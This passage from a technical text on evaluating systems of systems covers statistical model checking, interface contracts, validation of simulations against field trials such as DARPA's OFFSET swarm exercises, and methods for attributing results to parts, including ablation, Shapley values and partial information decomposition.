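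The mixed team also benefited from using the operator selectively. When the planner requested guidance only at risky moments, the mission took about 8 time steps. When the operator guided every move, it took about 17, and the robots found no more objects. Without any guidance, the robots found an average of 2.46 objects, and both usually broke down.

The second test used the course from the contest's final, with 121 sectors, 40 objects and seven robots. Ginting and colleagues varied how capable the robots were and what share of the sectors had radio contact with the base. More radio coverage helped a great deal at first, but beyond about 90% it added little, because robots usually made it back from the few sectors without a signal. Better robots made a large difference when coverage was good, because they could explore further, but when it was poor even the best were often lost along with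 their finds.

The 90% figure is for radio coverage, not how much of the course the robots explored, and it depends on this map and these failure rates. The result might differ on a course whose last 10% was one long, dangerous tunnel full of objects.

The model also leaves out congestion. It calculates each robot's movements and breakdowns separately, so two robots can never block each other in a narrow passage. In the real final, Team CoSTAR had trouble with congestion on the first day. Ginting and colleagues warn that too many robots can cause it, but they could not have found this with their model. The next section examines the same problem in a drone swarm.

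### Statistical model checking

*Statistical model checking* determines how many runs are enough by treating each run as a trial that either succeeds or fails. The tester writes the outcome as a property over time, runs randomized simulations, and counts how often the property holds.

The property has to be precise enough for a computer to check. For DANSE, a European research project on systems of systems, Arnold, Boyer and Legay (2013), in *Contracts and Behavioral Patterns for SoS*, designed a language in which engineers fill in patterns that read almost like English. One pattern is "whenever [A] occurs, [B] occurs within [a, b]". At the guarded site, this could become "whenever someone climbs the fence, a guard reaches that person within 420 seconds". Software then translates the sentence into a formula of temporal logic:

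G≤k (climb → F≤420 reached)

G means "at every moment" and F means "at some moment", each up to the limit in its subscript, and k is the length of the part of the run being checked. The limits must be finite because every simulation ends. If someone climbs the fence one minute before the end, the guards may not have time to respond, so the simulation should continue for at least 420 seconds after the last climb being checked.

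The share of successful runs is an estimate of the true success rate in the simulation. To have a probability of at least 1 − δ that the estimate is within ε of that rate, it is enough to do n independent runs, where

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

| Confidence (1 − δ) | Error (ε) | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1 | 185 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 738 |
| 95% | 0.01 | 18,445 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 265 |
| 99% | 0.05 | 1,060 |

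Halving the error takes four times as many runs, but raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes less than 50% more. The number of runs needed does not depend on the size of the system, although each run of a large system takes longer. Each arrangement at the stadium had only 30 runs. If each run gives a single success or failure, the formula then guarantees an error of no more than about 0.25 at 95% confidence.

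An owner who only wants to know whether the site meets its 80% target can instead use a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. If the true rate were 61%, a few dozen runs would usually show that the site misses the target. Rare disasters need special sampling methods, because an error of 0.01 is too large for an event that should happen less than once in 10,000 runs.

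DANSE tried the approach on a fictional city with ten districts, a fire headquarters, three fire stations and seven fire engines. In an early version, Arnold and colleagues estimated a 92.3% probability that the average burning area over four months would be at most 0.01% of the city.

Arnold, Baleani and colleagues (2017) later studied the fires in more detail in *An Application of SMC to continuous validation of heterogeneous systems*. They used 265 runs for each property, for an error of 0.1 at 99% confidence. Each run simulated 10,000 seconds in the city, or just under three hours.

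| Limit on the burning area | Runs that always stayed below it | Runs that stayed below it at least 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 230,000 m² (1% of the city) | 98% | 95% |
| 230 m² | 94% | 98% |
| 23 m² | 60% | 97% |
| 2.3 m² | 35% | Over 99% |

Small fires were common, but the fire service usually put them out quickly. Each figure comes from a separate set of runs, which is why the first row looks impossible, given that a run that always stays below the limit also does so at least 90% of the time. The difference is well within the allowed error.

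The simulation also produced an unwanted behaviour in which fires spread over entire districts. Arnold and colleagues noticed it in the plots, then wrote a property to measure how often it happened. It appeared in about 4% of runs, so given the allowed error, its true probability in the model was between 0 and 14%. They suggested adding fire engines.

If a real city lost a whole district in 4% of three-hour periods, it would lose one about every three days. The example was built to demonstrate the tools, and the paper notes that realistic probabilities have to come from observation. But it shows that the formula for n limits only the sampling error, which is the gap between the estimate and the simulation's own success rate. A million more runs would make the estimate of the simulated city's risk very precise, but they would not make the simulation more realistic.

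Two of DANSE's industrial partners applied the project's methods to their own systems. One checked the time between failures in an air traffic control case, and the other checked whether a national water network could keep supplying enough water when parts failed. The details are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how well the models matched the real systems.

### Interface contracts

A simulation needs a model of every part, and the owners of the parts may not provide one. In describing COMPASS, another European project, Fitzgerald, Riddle and colleagues say that the engineer of a system of systems is unlikely to have full information about each constituent system. If the local police respond to alarms at the guarded site, they probably won't share their dispatch software with the site's owner, but they might promise to arrive within a certain time.

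An *interface contract* records such promises. It states what a part assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. Suppose the owner buys a tracker and a drone to help the team find an intruder:

- *Tracker:* reports the intruder's position to within 20 metres, up to 10 seconds late.
- *Drone:* hovers over the reported point and shows everything within 50 metres of it.

Someone running at 5 metres a second covers 50 metres in 10 seconds. With the 20-metre error, the intruder may be 70 metres from the reported point. Both parts meet their specifications, but the operator sees an empty patch of grass. To work together, they have to satisfy

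position error + speed × delay ≤ camera radius

Here 20 + 5 × 10 = 70, which is more than 50. Limiting the delay to 6 seconds solves the problem, because 20 + 5 × 6 = 50. A camera that covers 70 metres or a tracker with no position error would also work.

Neither specification includes the intruder's speed, so someone comparing the two data sheets could easily miss the problem. A trial might not reveal it either. If a volunteer walks across the site at 1.5 metres a second, the distance never exceeds 35 metres and the drone finds the volunteer every time. The repaired version has no margin, so someone cycling at 8 metres a second would escape it. The drone's contract should therefore state its assumption that the person is still within 50 metres of the reported point, and the tracker's contract should state the speeds for which it can guarantee this.

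Arnold and colleagues define a contract as a pair, an assumption and a promise. A system satisfies the contract if the promise holds in every run in which the assumption holds. When the tracker is too late and the intruder has left the circle, the drone's assumption is false, so the drone satisfies its contract even though the intruder has got away. An estimate of how often the drone satisfies its contract would count those runs as successes, and would be 100% at a site where the tracker was always late. Engineers therefore need to check that each part's promise is strong enough to meet the next part's assumption, and to measure how often the assumption holds in practice.

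COMPASS checked contracts with formal models. *Fault Modelling in System-of-Systems Contracts* (2014) describes a contract pattern that restricts only the behaviour the other parts depend on, so that each owner can choose how to build the rest. Software can then check whether the contract allows every sequence of events that a part's model can produce. This covers all the modelled sequences, whereas statistical model checking samples them. But it requires a formal model of the part, and it gives a yes or no instead of a success rate.

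*Maintaining Emergence in Systems of Systems Integration* (Bryans, Fitzgerald and Payne, 2014) describes a COMPASS pilot study on audio and video devices. Bryans, Fitzgerald and Payne started from a property of the whole system, leader election, in which the devices have to agree on one of them to coordinate the rest. They then derived a specification for the individual devices that is sufficient to guarantee this property. A manufacturer could build a new device to the specification without seeing anyone else's software.

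The project also worked with Insiel, an Italian company whose software helps emergency call operators find and send ambulances. Newcastle University's *Symphony Case Study* describes how Insiel's engineers drew models of the whole response, including its people, and formally modelled some of its behaviour.

Formal contracts can be hard to read. *Modelling System of Systems Interface Contract Behaviour* (2017) acknowledges that expressions in the COMPASS language are useful for analysis but do not fit naturally with SysML, the diagram language that many systems engineers use. DANSE tried to avoid this problem with its near-English patterns. Readability matters more in a system of systems than elsewhere, because several owners must understand a contract before they can agree to it.

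A readable contract also helps when a part changes. If the police replace their radios, the site's owner can check whether the new delay is still within the limit without learning how the radios work. Developers now also write contracts between language-model agents, which a later section covers.

### Does the simulation match the real system?

*Validating* a simulation means checking whether it resembles the real system closely enough for the decision at hand. Honour calls the accuracy of simulations of systems of systems "always suspect". He recommends them mainly for scenarios that are too dangerous to run in real life or that would stop the system from doing essential work. These are also the scenarios in which a simulation is hardest to validate.

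Modellers can at least check the parts of a simulation. At the stadium, Barry and colleagues first used simple sensor models with a few fixed parameters, which made detection look much too easy. Crowd flow, humidity and even sunlight affect real sensors, so the team switched to detailed physical models. They also recommend building a second version of the whole simulation in different software and comparing the two. If both behave the same way, a programming error is less likely to explain the behaviour, but both could still share a false assumption.

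The simulation's time step also needs checking. The DANSE simulator detects some events only at the end of a step, so its timing can be wrong by up to one step. This error was acceptable in the project's own cases. For the tracker and drone, a simulation with 10-second steps could not reliably distinguish a delay of 6 seconds from one of 10, so it might miss the mismatch.

Comparing a simulation with field data is a stronger test. Ginting and colleagues compared theirs with one of Team CoSTAR's runs in the contest's final:

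| | Simulation (average) | Live run |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the course explored | 73% | 60% |
| Objects found | 14 of 40 | 11 of 20 |
| Share of objects found | 35% | 55% |

The paper describes the live result as close to the simulation. This is fair for the number of objects found and roughly fair for the area explored, but the simulated robots explored more of the course and found a much smaller share of the objects. The live run had half as many objects to find, so the tasks were not quite the same. The model also used the organisers' description of that course, and there was only one live run to compare it with. A more convincing test would be to fix the model in advance, predict the results on a course it had never been used for, and then run the robots there.

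Comparing the intermediate steps also helps, because errors can cancel out. Suppose a simulation of the guarded site makes the operator a minute too fast and the team a minute too slow. It could predict the right success rate and still lead the owner to spend money on faster guards when the real delay is at the operator's screen. Timing each step separately would expose both errors.

People are the hardest part to model. The operator in Ginting and colleagues' model can guide one robot at a time but never gets distracted, whereas an operator in Robinson and colleagues' search missions took almost 11 minutes to look at one detection. DANSE modelled some human variation by drawing a new duration each time a simulated person repeated a task. When modellers have no data on how a quantity varies, Arnold and colleagues suggest treating every value in its range as equally likely.

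That can change the answer a lot. If the guarded site's owner knew only that the response took between 2 and 12 minutes, and treated all times in that range as equally likely, the estimated probability of interruption would be 0.34 instead of 0.61. The estimate is lower more because the owner lacks information than because the guards are slow.

Some assumptions cannot be checked in advance. There are very few stadium bombers to observe, so the rule that they detonate when cornered is largely a guess. Even a good model of intruders may fail once they learn how the site works. Honour proposes continuing to validate while the system is in use, by recording how it responds to real events and sometimes staging events. At the guarded site, the owner could log the time of every alarm, decision and arrival, and rerun the simulation whenever the recorded times no longer match those assumed in it.

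## Testing the assembled system in the field

A simulation of the guarded site contains only what someone thought to include. A real climb on a wet night can also involve mud, a gate that sticks and a guard without the usual torch. But field trials are slow and expensive, and it can be hard to work out why one failed, so it makes sense to look for simple faults first and build up to testing the whole system.

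### The order of trials

| Stage | Example at the guarded site | What it can reveal for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| Parts alone | Climb past one sensor; time the team's run | Whether each part does its own job |
| Pairs across an interface | Send the tracker's positions to the drone while someone runs | Assumptions that don't match, such as a delay that puts the runner outside the camera's view |
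| Real people and equipment with simulated parts | Send 60 simulated false alarms an hour, and an occasional simulated intruder, to a real operator's screen | Human limits, under loads that are rare or costly to stage |
| The whole in realistic conditions | Pay people to climb the fence on ordinary nights | Interactions that nobody put in the simulation |

This order also makes failures easier to explain. If the drone shows an empty patch of grass in a full trial, the cause could be the tracker, the drone, the link or the operator. There are fewer causes to check if the tracker and drone have already worked together at running speed.

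In a system of systems, different organisations run different stages. Honour points out that each owner tests its own system, and that there may be nobody responsible for testing the whole. One solution is to check the whole during the realistic trials that owners already run on their own systems with experienced operators. However, such trials are hard to control or repeat and lack "ground truth", a reliable record of what happened. Paid climbers would supply that record at the guarded site, and role-players could do so at the border.

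Honour also uses the US Army's Future Combat Systems programme to show what can happen when requirements stay fixed while everything else changes. The programme tried to pass firm requirements down to every part. Over six years of work, its expected first deployment moved seven years further away, and the Department of Defense cancelled it.

### Choosing the conditions

Suppose the owner of the guarded site lists ten conditions that might affect the result, each either present or absent. They can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, which would take almost three years at one climb a night. But if a fault needs only one or two of the conditions, six runs are enough to produce it:

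| Condition | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Run 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Darkness | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Strong wind | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Operator near the end of a shift | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Intruder crawls | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Busy alarm screen | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Spare radios in use | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
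| Climb on the far side | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Generator power | – | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Guards out on patrol | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every condition is absent in run 1 and present in three of the other five runs. There are ten ways to choose three runs out of five, and each condition has a different one. Any two of these choices share at least one run, so any two conditions occur together at least once. Since no two choices are identical, each condition in a pair also occurs at least once without the other.

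Tests that cover every pair of conditions can still miss a fault that needs three. Suppose that rain delays the outer alarm by 50 seconds, a busy screen delays the operator by 50, and being out on patrol delays the guards by 50. The intruder needs 420 seconds from the outer fence, and the response normally takes about 300. Any two of the delays lengthen the response to 400 seconds, which is still fast enough, but all three lengthen it to 450, and the guards arrive too late. In the table, each pair of these conditions occurs together, but all three never do.

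This kind of fault is a particular risk when a capability depends on three parts, because each part may tolerate difficult conditions only while the other two are working well. The six runs leave out 30 of the 120 possible trios of conditions. Twelve well-chosen runs would cover every setting of any three conditions, which is little extra testing for the added protection.

These designs work best for faults that appear every time the conditions are right. If a combination causes a failure only half the time, a single run has an even chance of missing it. The weather can also make a design impossible to follow. Run 3 requires strong wind and a quiet alarm screen, but wind is one cause of alarms.

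### How many trials

Covering the conditions does not show how often the system succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. To support a rate of at least 90% at 95% confidence, the tester needs enough trials that a system with a 90% rate would have no more than a 5% chance of passing them all. Since 0.9²⁹ is 0.047, 29 trials without a failure are enough. Each failure the tester allows makes the test longer:

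| Success rate to support | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The tester has to choose a column before starting. Otherwise, it is tempting to add trials after each failure until the result looks good enough.

Good systems can also easily fail short tests. If the guarded site stopped 90% of intruders, well above the owner's 80% target, it would have only a 23% chance of stopping 14 in a row. A test with 30 climbs and two failures allowed would raise the site's chance of passing to 41%. A site that stopped 61% would have about a 0.1% chance of passing the 14-climb test.

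All these numbers assume that the trials are independent. If the owner runs 30 climbs on three nights, the ten on each night share the same weather and probably the same operator. A common approximation for the number of independent trials they are worth is

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of trials, m is the number per night and ρ is the correlation between results on the same night. If ρ is 0.3, the 30 climbs are worth about eight. Thirty successes in a row would then support a rate of about 69%, instead of just over 90%.

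People also carry effects from one trial into the next. In Robinson and colleagues' search missions, operators had already seen each course by the second run. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, which describes two studies published in 2026, reports a subtler effect among 34 people who monitored simulated drone swarms. After a small reduction in the number of drones, they continued to feel a higher workload, although their performance hardly changed. Large changes in either direction weakened this effect. A tester who always works down from large swarms to small ones in small steps may therefore overestimate how demanding the small ones are, so it helps to put the trials in random order.

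An opponent who learns during the test can make the average result misleading. Suppose the guards stop 61% of the first 20 climbers, then one climber finds the gap behind the bins and tells the next ten, of whom the guards stop 37%. The average over all 30 is 53%, which is too low for intruders who don't know about the gap and too high for those who do. More climbs would make this average more precise but no more useful. It is better for testers to let the climbers compare notes, to report each round separately, and to start a new count whenever the climbers change tactics.

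### OFFSET's mock battles

DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics programme (OFFSET) was one of the largest field tests of people working with robots. It gave two teams the same kind of mission at US military urban training sites. Raytheon BBN led the CCAST team, and Northrop Grumman built a separate system called RISE.

The last exercise took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, on a site about 300 metres across with more than 40 buildings. In the scenario, an enemy was developing a "weaponized contagion" somewhere in the compound. The robots had to scout the site, find the important targets and secure them.

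Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023) report in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* that the organisers put out 1,901 printed markers, similar to barcodes, to represent enemies, bombs, medics and clues. Some came with small computers that could "neutralise" an approaching robot over Bluetooth, and the robot then had to stop its task until a medic revived it. Securing certain targets was an emergent capability, because it required several robots at once, carrying the right combination of simulated equipment.

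### CCAST's swarm and the crowded launch area

CCAST's swarm grew with each exercise in the table. The figures are the largest numbers of real vehicles:

| Exercise | Drones | Ground robots |
|---|---|---|
| Third | 55 | 30 |
| Fourth | 50 | 60 |
| Sixth and last | 139 | 44 |

The organisers cancelled the fifth exercise. CCAST's final fleet had 183 vehicles, fewer than the 250 it had planned, and the team did not launch them all at once, partly because DARPA deliberately limited the launch area. Most of the vehicles were less than half a metre across, but their satellite positioning could be wrong by up to 5 metres. The team's safety rules required at least 2 metres between drones, 6 between ground robots, and 4 between a drone and a ground robot. At those distances, the launch area the team expected at Fort Campbell had room for 206 of the 240 vehicles in its plan.

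In *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, Brown and Adams (2023) simulated 60 drones taking off to scan 12 buildings. Each building needed five drones, four for the sides and one for the roof. They varied the spacing from 2 to 5 metres and the number of launch waves from one to six, ran each arrangement 20 times, and recorded how often drones were blocked and for how long.

At the Fort Campbell site, counting only blockages would have led testers to choose one of the worst layouts. A spacing of 2 metres produced the fewest blockages but significantly longer total delays than 4 or 5 metres. There were fewer blockages because drones stuck over the launch area never got far enough to block one another elsewhere.

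Launching in two or three waves usually reduced the delays, but more waves sometimes increased them again. The best number of waves depended on which buildings the drones had to scan. Packing the drones in a hexagonal pattern saved space but made congestion worse.

Brown and Adams then compared the simulator with a real shift on 16 November, when the team set out 81 drones and 10 ground robots. They ran the same opening plan 20 times in simulation and compared the first hour:

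| | Real shift | Simulation (average) |
|---|---|---|
| New blockages at the start | 31 | 38 |
| Blockages under 30 seconds | 195 | 203 |
| Blockages of 30 to 60 seconds | 46 | 17 |

The blockages also tended to occur at similar times in the simulation and the real shift, with a correlation of 0.82, which is good evidence for using the simulator to compare launch layouts. The simulator was less accurate near the targets. Simulated drones crowded around one heavily defended building, but in the real shift the defences neutralised the drones before they could crowd together. The simulator included neither enemies nor the orders that the human commander gave after the opening plan.

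Much of the pace depended on batteries and safety rules. The drones could fly for 10 to 20 minutes, while shifts lasted up to three and a half hours. A blocked drone had to hover, using up power before it had done anything useful. Drones returned to where they had taken off so people could find them and change their batteries, but this added to the traffic over the launch area. On 16 November most had returned within 15 minutes. A person carrying a Bluetooth "medic" device then had to wait until it was safe to walk among them and revive those the enemy had neutralised.

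### One commander and a hundred robots

CCAST's system was meant to let one operator deploy and monitor up to 250 vehicles. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured how hard the job was for the two people who took turns as "swarm commander" in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* The commander wore a virtual reality headset and mostly gave group orders such as "survey this building", and software chose which vehicles would carry them out.

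Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, along with the noise in the room. An algorithm turned these readings into a workload score every five seconds, and a score of 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload. Over 12 shifts, four of them entirely virtual because of rain, 377 of 12,181 scores (about 3%) were that high.

This percentage is less certain than it might seem from the number of scores. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the visual workload scores came from averages in a model of a different task, supervising a single aircraft. They would therefore miss peaks in visual workload, and one commander considered vision the largest part of the job. The noise meter also failed during every shift, and stress probably inflated the physical part of the score. Both commanders had helped develop the system and used it for hours every week, so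 a newly trained soldier might find it much harder.

The times of overload are more informative than the average:

- *During a demonstration:* On 16 November, distinguished visitors watched the first 35 minutes, and the team tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible. The commander was overloaded for 16% of that time and about 5% of the rest of the shift.
- *While checking on the vehicles:* Later that day, the commander was overloaded for 3 minutes 35 seconds while trying to work out which vehicles were active, neutralised or short of power.
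- *During a breakdown:* The longest overload, 4 minutes 15 seconds, came on 17 November, when network and software faults stopped the commander from getting orders through.

On 17 November the mobile network needed repeated restarts for the first hour and a half, and each one meant restarting every vehicle. Gusts reached 28 miles an hour. When the drones launched, some of the older ones began falling almost immediately. The commander's display was not receiving their positions, so it took several minutes to start ordering them home. Fan-out would not predict this workload because it treats each robot as a separate demand on the operator, and here one network fault affected them all.

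Adams and colleagues answer their title question with "Yes!", but their results support a narrower claim, that one expert can direct about a hundred real and virtual vehicles over a two-hour shift if other people keep them running. The shift on 16 November involved 103 different vehicles, but only after the team had added 30 virtual ones, and the 103 were not all active at once. The commander's colleagues changed batteries, watched for hazards, ran the software that assigned vehicles to tasks, and sometimes passed on the team leader's instructions.

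Two days later, both commanders worked together, each responsible for half of the team's area. The team had set out 140 real vehicles, yet the commander whose workload it measured was never overloaded. But network faults left the commanders waiting for much of the shift, so it is hard to tell how much the division of labour helped. Near the end, one of them ordered five drones to a fortified target that took several vehicles to secure, but only one drone took off.

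### The five human roles in Northrop Grumman's team

Northrop Grumman brought 274 vehicles to Fort Campbell and eventually had 174 in use at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground, under one operator. That operator drew areas and routes on a map, and software turned the drawings into orders for groups of robots. Over several exercises, the team had found that it needed five roles to avoid overloading anyone:

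- *Swarm commander:* sets the objectives and changes the plan as the mission develops.
- *Swarm operator:* turns the plan into orders for the robots and reports what they find.
- *Swarm health engineer:* monitors the network and fixes faults remotely.
- *Field operations officer:* manages launches, recovery, repairs and safety.
- *Field support:* moves, repairs and recovers the vehicles.

At the last exercise, one person filled each of the first four roles, eight or nine people provided field support, and a network engineer from a supplier also helped. With 174 vehicles, that is about 13 vehicles per person. Some of the work existed only because of the exercise's safety rules and cheap hardware, and Taranta and colleagues expect to need fewer support staff as the technology improves. Still, a buyer who budgets for only one person to run 174 robots will have too few staff.

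The figure of 174 also shows little about whether the robots could complete the mission. It counts vehicles in use, so it is closer to a measure of performance than a measure of effectiveness. Errors in sensing and positioning kept the ground robots from moving precisely enough to enter buildings, so the team mainly took part in the opening phase of deployment and reconnaissance, before the phase of securing targets. It did well in the opening phase, and in one run with 100 robots it detected about 600 markers in the first 20 minutes.

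Earlier exercises had exposed faults that appeared only in real streets or at a larger scale, and that a test of one robot, or of two exchanging messages in a car park, would have missed. The team's first network used fixed Wi-Fi access points, which left large dead zones among the concrete buildings. It switched to a mesh network, in which the robots relay one another's messages, but found that the network's standard messaging software could not handle more than a few tens of robots.

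### Mixing real and simulated vehicles

Both teams could run real and virtual vehicles together under the same controls. This let them try new behaviour without transporting hundreds of robots. At Fort Campbell, Northrop Grumman wrote a new landing procedure, checked it in simulation within two hours, and used it with more than 70 real drones the same day.

The method can test a part that does not exist yet. At an earlier exercise, two of Northrop Grumman's partners flew real drones around buildings with a simulated sensor that could see through walls. Software generated the data the sensor would have detected, including some uncertainty, and used this data to produce floor plans.

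CCAST's virtual drones could not block real drones or be blocked by them, so adding 30 virtual drones gave the commander more to supervise without crowding the launch area further. Trials that mix real and virtual drones can test the commander and the display, but they understate the congestion that the same number of real drones would cause.

Mixing real and virtual vehicles in a field test can also create hazards. CCAST's software would assign both kinds to the same request, and at one point the commander had to select only the virtual ones by hand. A mistake could have launched a real drone near the safety crew. The commander recalled feeling "red lined" in such situations. Some of the workload in those shifts therefore came from the test method and would not exist in a fully real swarm.

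### Measuring the joint result

OFFSET's shifts differed in weather, fleet, mission and commander, and the organisers changed the markers between them. This variety helped find faults. But CCAST completed only 20 shifts at the last exercise, some of them mainly to get the system working. Even if every shift had gone perfectly, there would have been too few to support a claim of a 90% success rate.

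Oberacker and colleagues' 2026 quarry trial had a clearer joint outcome, with the robots and people together identifying 18 of 32 targets. All the targets shared one run, one operator and the loss of the same robot, so they don't count as 32 independent trials. If that robot hadn't got wet, the team might have done much better. To estimate how often such a team succeeds, someone would need to repeat the whole run on different days, with different operators and targets in new places.

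## Showing that the combination produces the result

Suppose the owner of the guarded site pays 30 people to climb the fence, and the guards stop 25 of them. The site works, but the sensors may have contributed little, because the guards might have met most of the climbers while on patrol. To find out whether the combination produced the result, the owner has to compare it with the results the same parts produce in other arrangements.

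### Fair comparisons

One comparison is between the combination and its best part alone. At the site with nine sensors, the probability of interruption was 0.49 with the operator alone and 0.68 when software also labelled alarms "person" or "animal". This comparison leaves out the software alone. If the software sent its "person" alarms straight to the team's hut, the team would not have to wait for the operator, and the probability would be about 0.80.

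Without an operator, the team would respond to 216 false alarms in a twelve-hour night, and the owner allows two. Although the operator seems to make the site worse, a fair comparison tests every arrangement against the whole required outcome, including the limit on wasted call-outs.

Keeping all the parts but cutting the links between them shows what communication adds. In the calculation, the site stops nobody without an operator, because the team stays in its hut until it is called. Real guards who got no calls would go on patrol. If patrols alone stopped 15% of climbers, the links would add 0.46, not 0.61. Karam and colleagues warn that exchanging messages does not in itself show that robots need the messages. A stricter test replaces current messages with old ones. This keeps the message traffic the same, so any loss in performance comes from the lack of current information.

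Teams also tend to use more time, money or computing than one part does, so a fair comparison holds the scarce resource equal. Suppose a drone has a 50% chance of spotting a lost hiker each time it flies over a valley, and each pass is independent. Four drones that share maps and fly one pass each find the hiker 90% of the time. One drone flying four passes would find the hiker 1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94% of the time. So would four drones that ignored one another, which suggests that sharing maps lowered the chance of finding the hiker. The four drones do finish in a quarter of the time, however, so if the hiker is freezing, the comparison should hold time equal.

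### Ablation and its trap

*Ablation* means removing or disabling one part of a system and measuring what the system loses. It is the most direct test of whether the system needs that part, but the losses are easy to misread. The table compares the guarded site with two independent sensors that each detect 80% of intruders and together detect 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96%.

| System | Whole | Without one part | Loss | Sum of the losses |
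|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors, operator and response team | 0.61 | 0 | 0.61 | 1.83 |
| Two independent sensors | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

At the guarded site, the losses from removing each part separately add up to three times what the site achieves, because removing any one part loses everything the three achieve together. For the two sensors, the separate losses add up to too little, because each sensor largely makes up for the loss of the other. The separate losses total 0.32, but removing both sensors loses 0.96.

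Small losses are also hard to measure. A tester needs about 60 trials with both sensors and another 60 with one to have an 80% chance of telling 0.96 from 0.80 at the usual 5% significance level.

The size of a loss also depends on how the remaining parts are allowed to respond. Removing the operator causes a loss of 0.61 for the site if the alarms still go to the operator's empty chair, but not if they go to the team's hut instead.

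### Dividing the credit

The *Shapley value*, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, divides a result into shares that always add up to the whole. Imagine that the parts join one at a time, and record how much the result rises as each one arrives. A part's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders of joining. For n parts, the value of part i is

φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

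Here v(S) is the result with only the parts in S, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out part i. The factorial fraction is the share of all orderings of the parts in which exactly the parts in S come before i.

The guarded site's three parts can be added in six orders. Whichever part is added last raises the result from 0 to 0.61. Each part is last in two of the six orders, so its average contribution is 0.61 / 3, or about 0.20. With the two sensors, the first one added contributes 0.80 and the second contributes 0.16, so each averages 0.48 across the two orders.

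These shares add up properly, but a designer cannot use them to predict what would happen if a part failed. Losing a part with a share of 0.20 reduces the guarded site's result to zero, while losing a sensor with a share of 0.48 reduces the result by only 0.16. The designer also cannot tell from the shares whether the parts depend on one another. Three guard posts that had no contact with one another and each stopped a different 20% of intruders would have almost the same shares as the sensors, operator and team.

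Equal shares don't mean that equal spending will bring equal improvement, either. A perfectly accurate operator would raise the probability of interruption only to 0.66, compared with 0.75 for a team that was a minute faster.

The shares also depend on how the analyst counts the parts. If each of the three lines of sensors counts as a separate part, the sensors' combined share falls from 0.20 to 0.17, and the operator's and team's shares rise to 0.22 each. For a small system, it is better to show the designer the result for every combination of parts. Three parts have only eight combinations, but ten have 1,024, which usually means simulating them or testing a sample.

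### Synergy as information

Another approach measures how much the parts, taken together, reveal about an outcome. *Mutual information* is the average amount that knowing one thing reveals about another. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the amount needed to know the result of a fair coin toss.

Suppose a door at the guarded site has a sensor that records whether it opened and a reader that records card swipes. If the door opens without a swipe, or someone swipes and the door stays shut, something is wrong.

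| Door opened | Card swiped | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No |

If all four rows are equally likely, someone who knows only that the door opened has a 50% chance of guessing correctly whether there is a mismatch. The door record and the card record each give 0 bits of information about the mismatch on their own, but together they give 1 bit. Logicians call this rule "exclusive or", and it is the standard example of pure synergy.

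*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates synergy and redundancy with a pair of letters. If one letter is in code and the other explains how to decode it, the reader needs both, so the letters are synergistic. If both contain the same plain message, they are redundant. These two effects are hard to separate with ordinary information theory.

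*Partial information decomposition*, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, tries to separate them. It splits the information that two sources, X₁ and X₂, give about a target Y into redundancy R, synergy S, and the information unique to each source, U₁ and U₂:

I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

Data can supply the three quantities on the left, but there are four unknowns on the right. Subtracting the first two lines from the third gives only the difference between synergy and redundancy:

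S − R = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − I(X₁; Y) − I(X₂; Y)

Calculating synergy (S) and redundancy (R) separately requires a definition of redundancy, and researchers disagree about which to use. Suppose an intruder is equally likely to be in any quarter of a field. One camera shows whether the intruder is in the north or south half, and another shows east or west. Each camera gives 1 bit about the quarter and the two together give 2 bits, so S − R = 0. The natural reading is that each camera contributes its own bit, with no redundancy or synergy. Under Williams and Beer's original measure, however, the cameras have 1 bit of redundancy, so the synergy must also be 1 bit. Critics soon objected that the measure treats sources that give the same amount of information as if they gave the same information.

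Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches since then, and no consensus on which is best. Part of the trouble is that no measure can have every property people want. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, proved that three ordinary properties of information cannot all hold:

- *No negative amounts.* Every piece of the decomposition is zero or more.
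- *Indifference to labels.* Renaming the possible values changes nothing.
- *The chain rule.* The information about a two-part target is the information about one part, plus the information about the other once the first is known.

Liardi and colleagues explain why applying the chain rule to redundancy gives inconsistent results. Two independent bits are completely redundant for someone who already knows whether they match, because each bit then reveals the other. For someone who already knows one of the bits, the two have no remaining information in common. Adding up the redundancy piece by piece therefore gives either 1 bit or 0, depending on the order.

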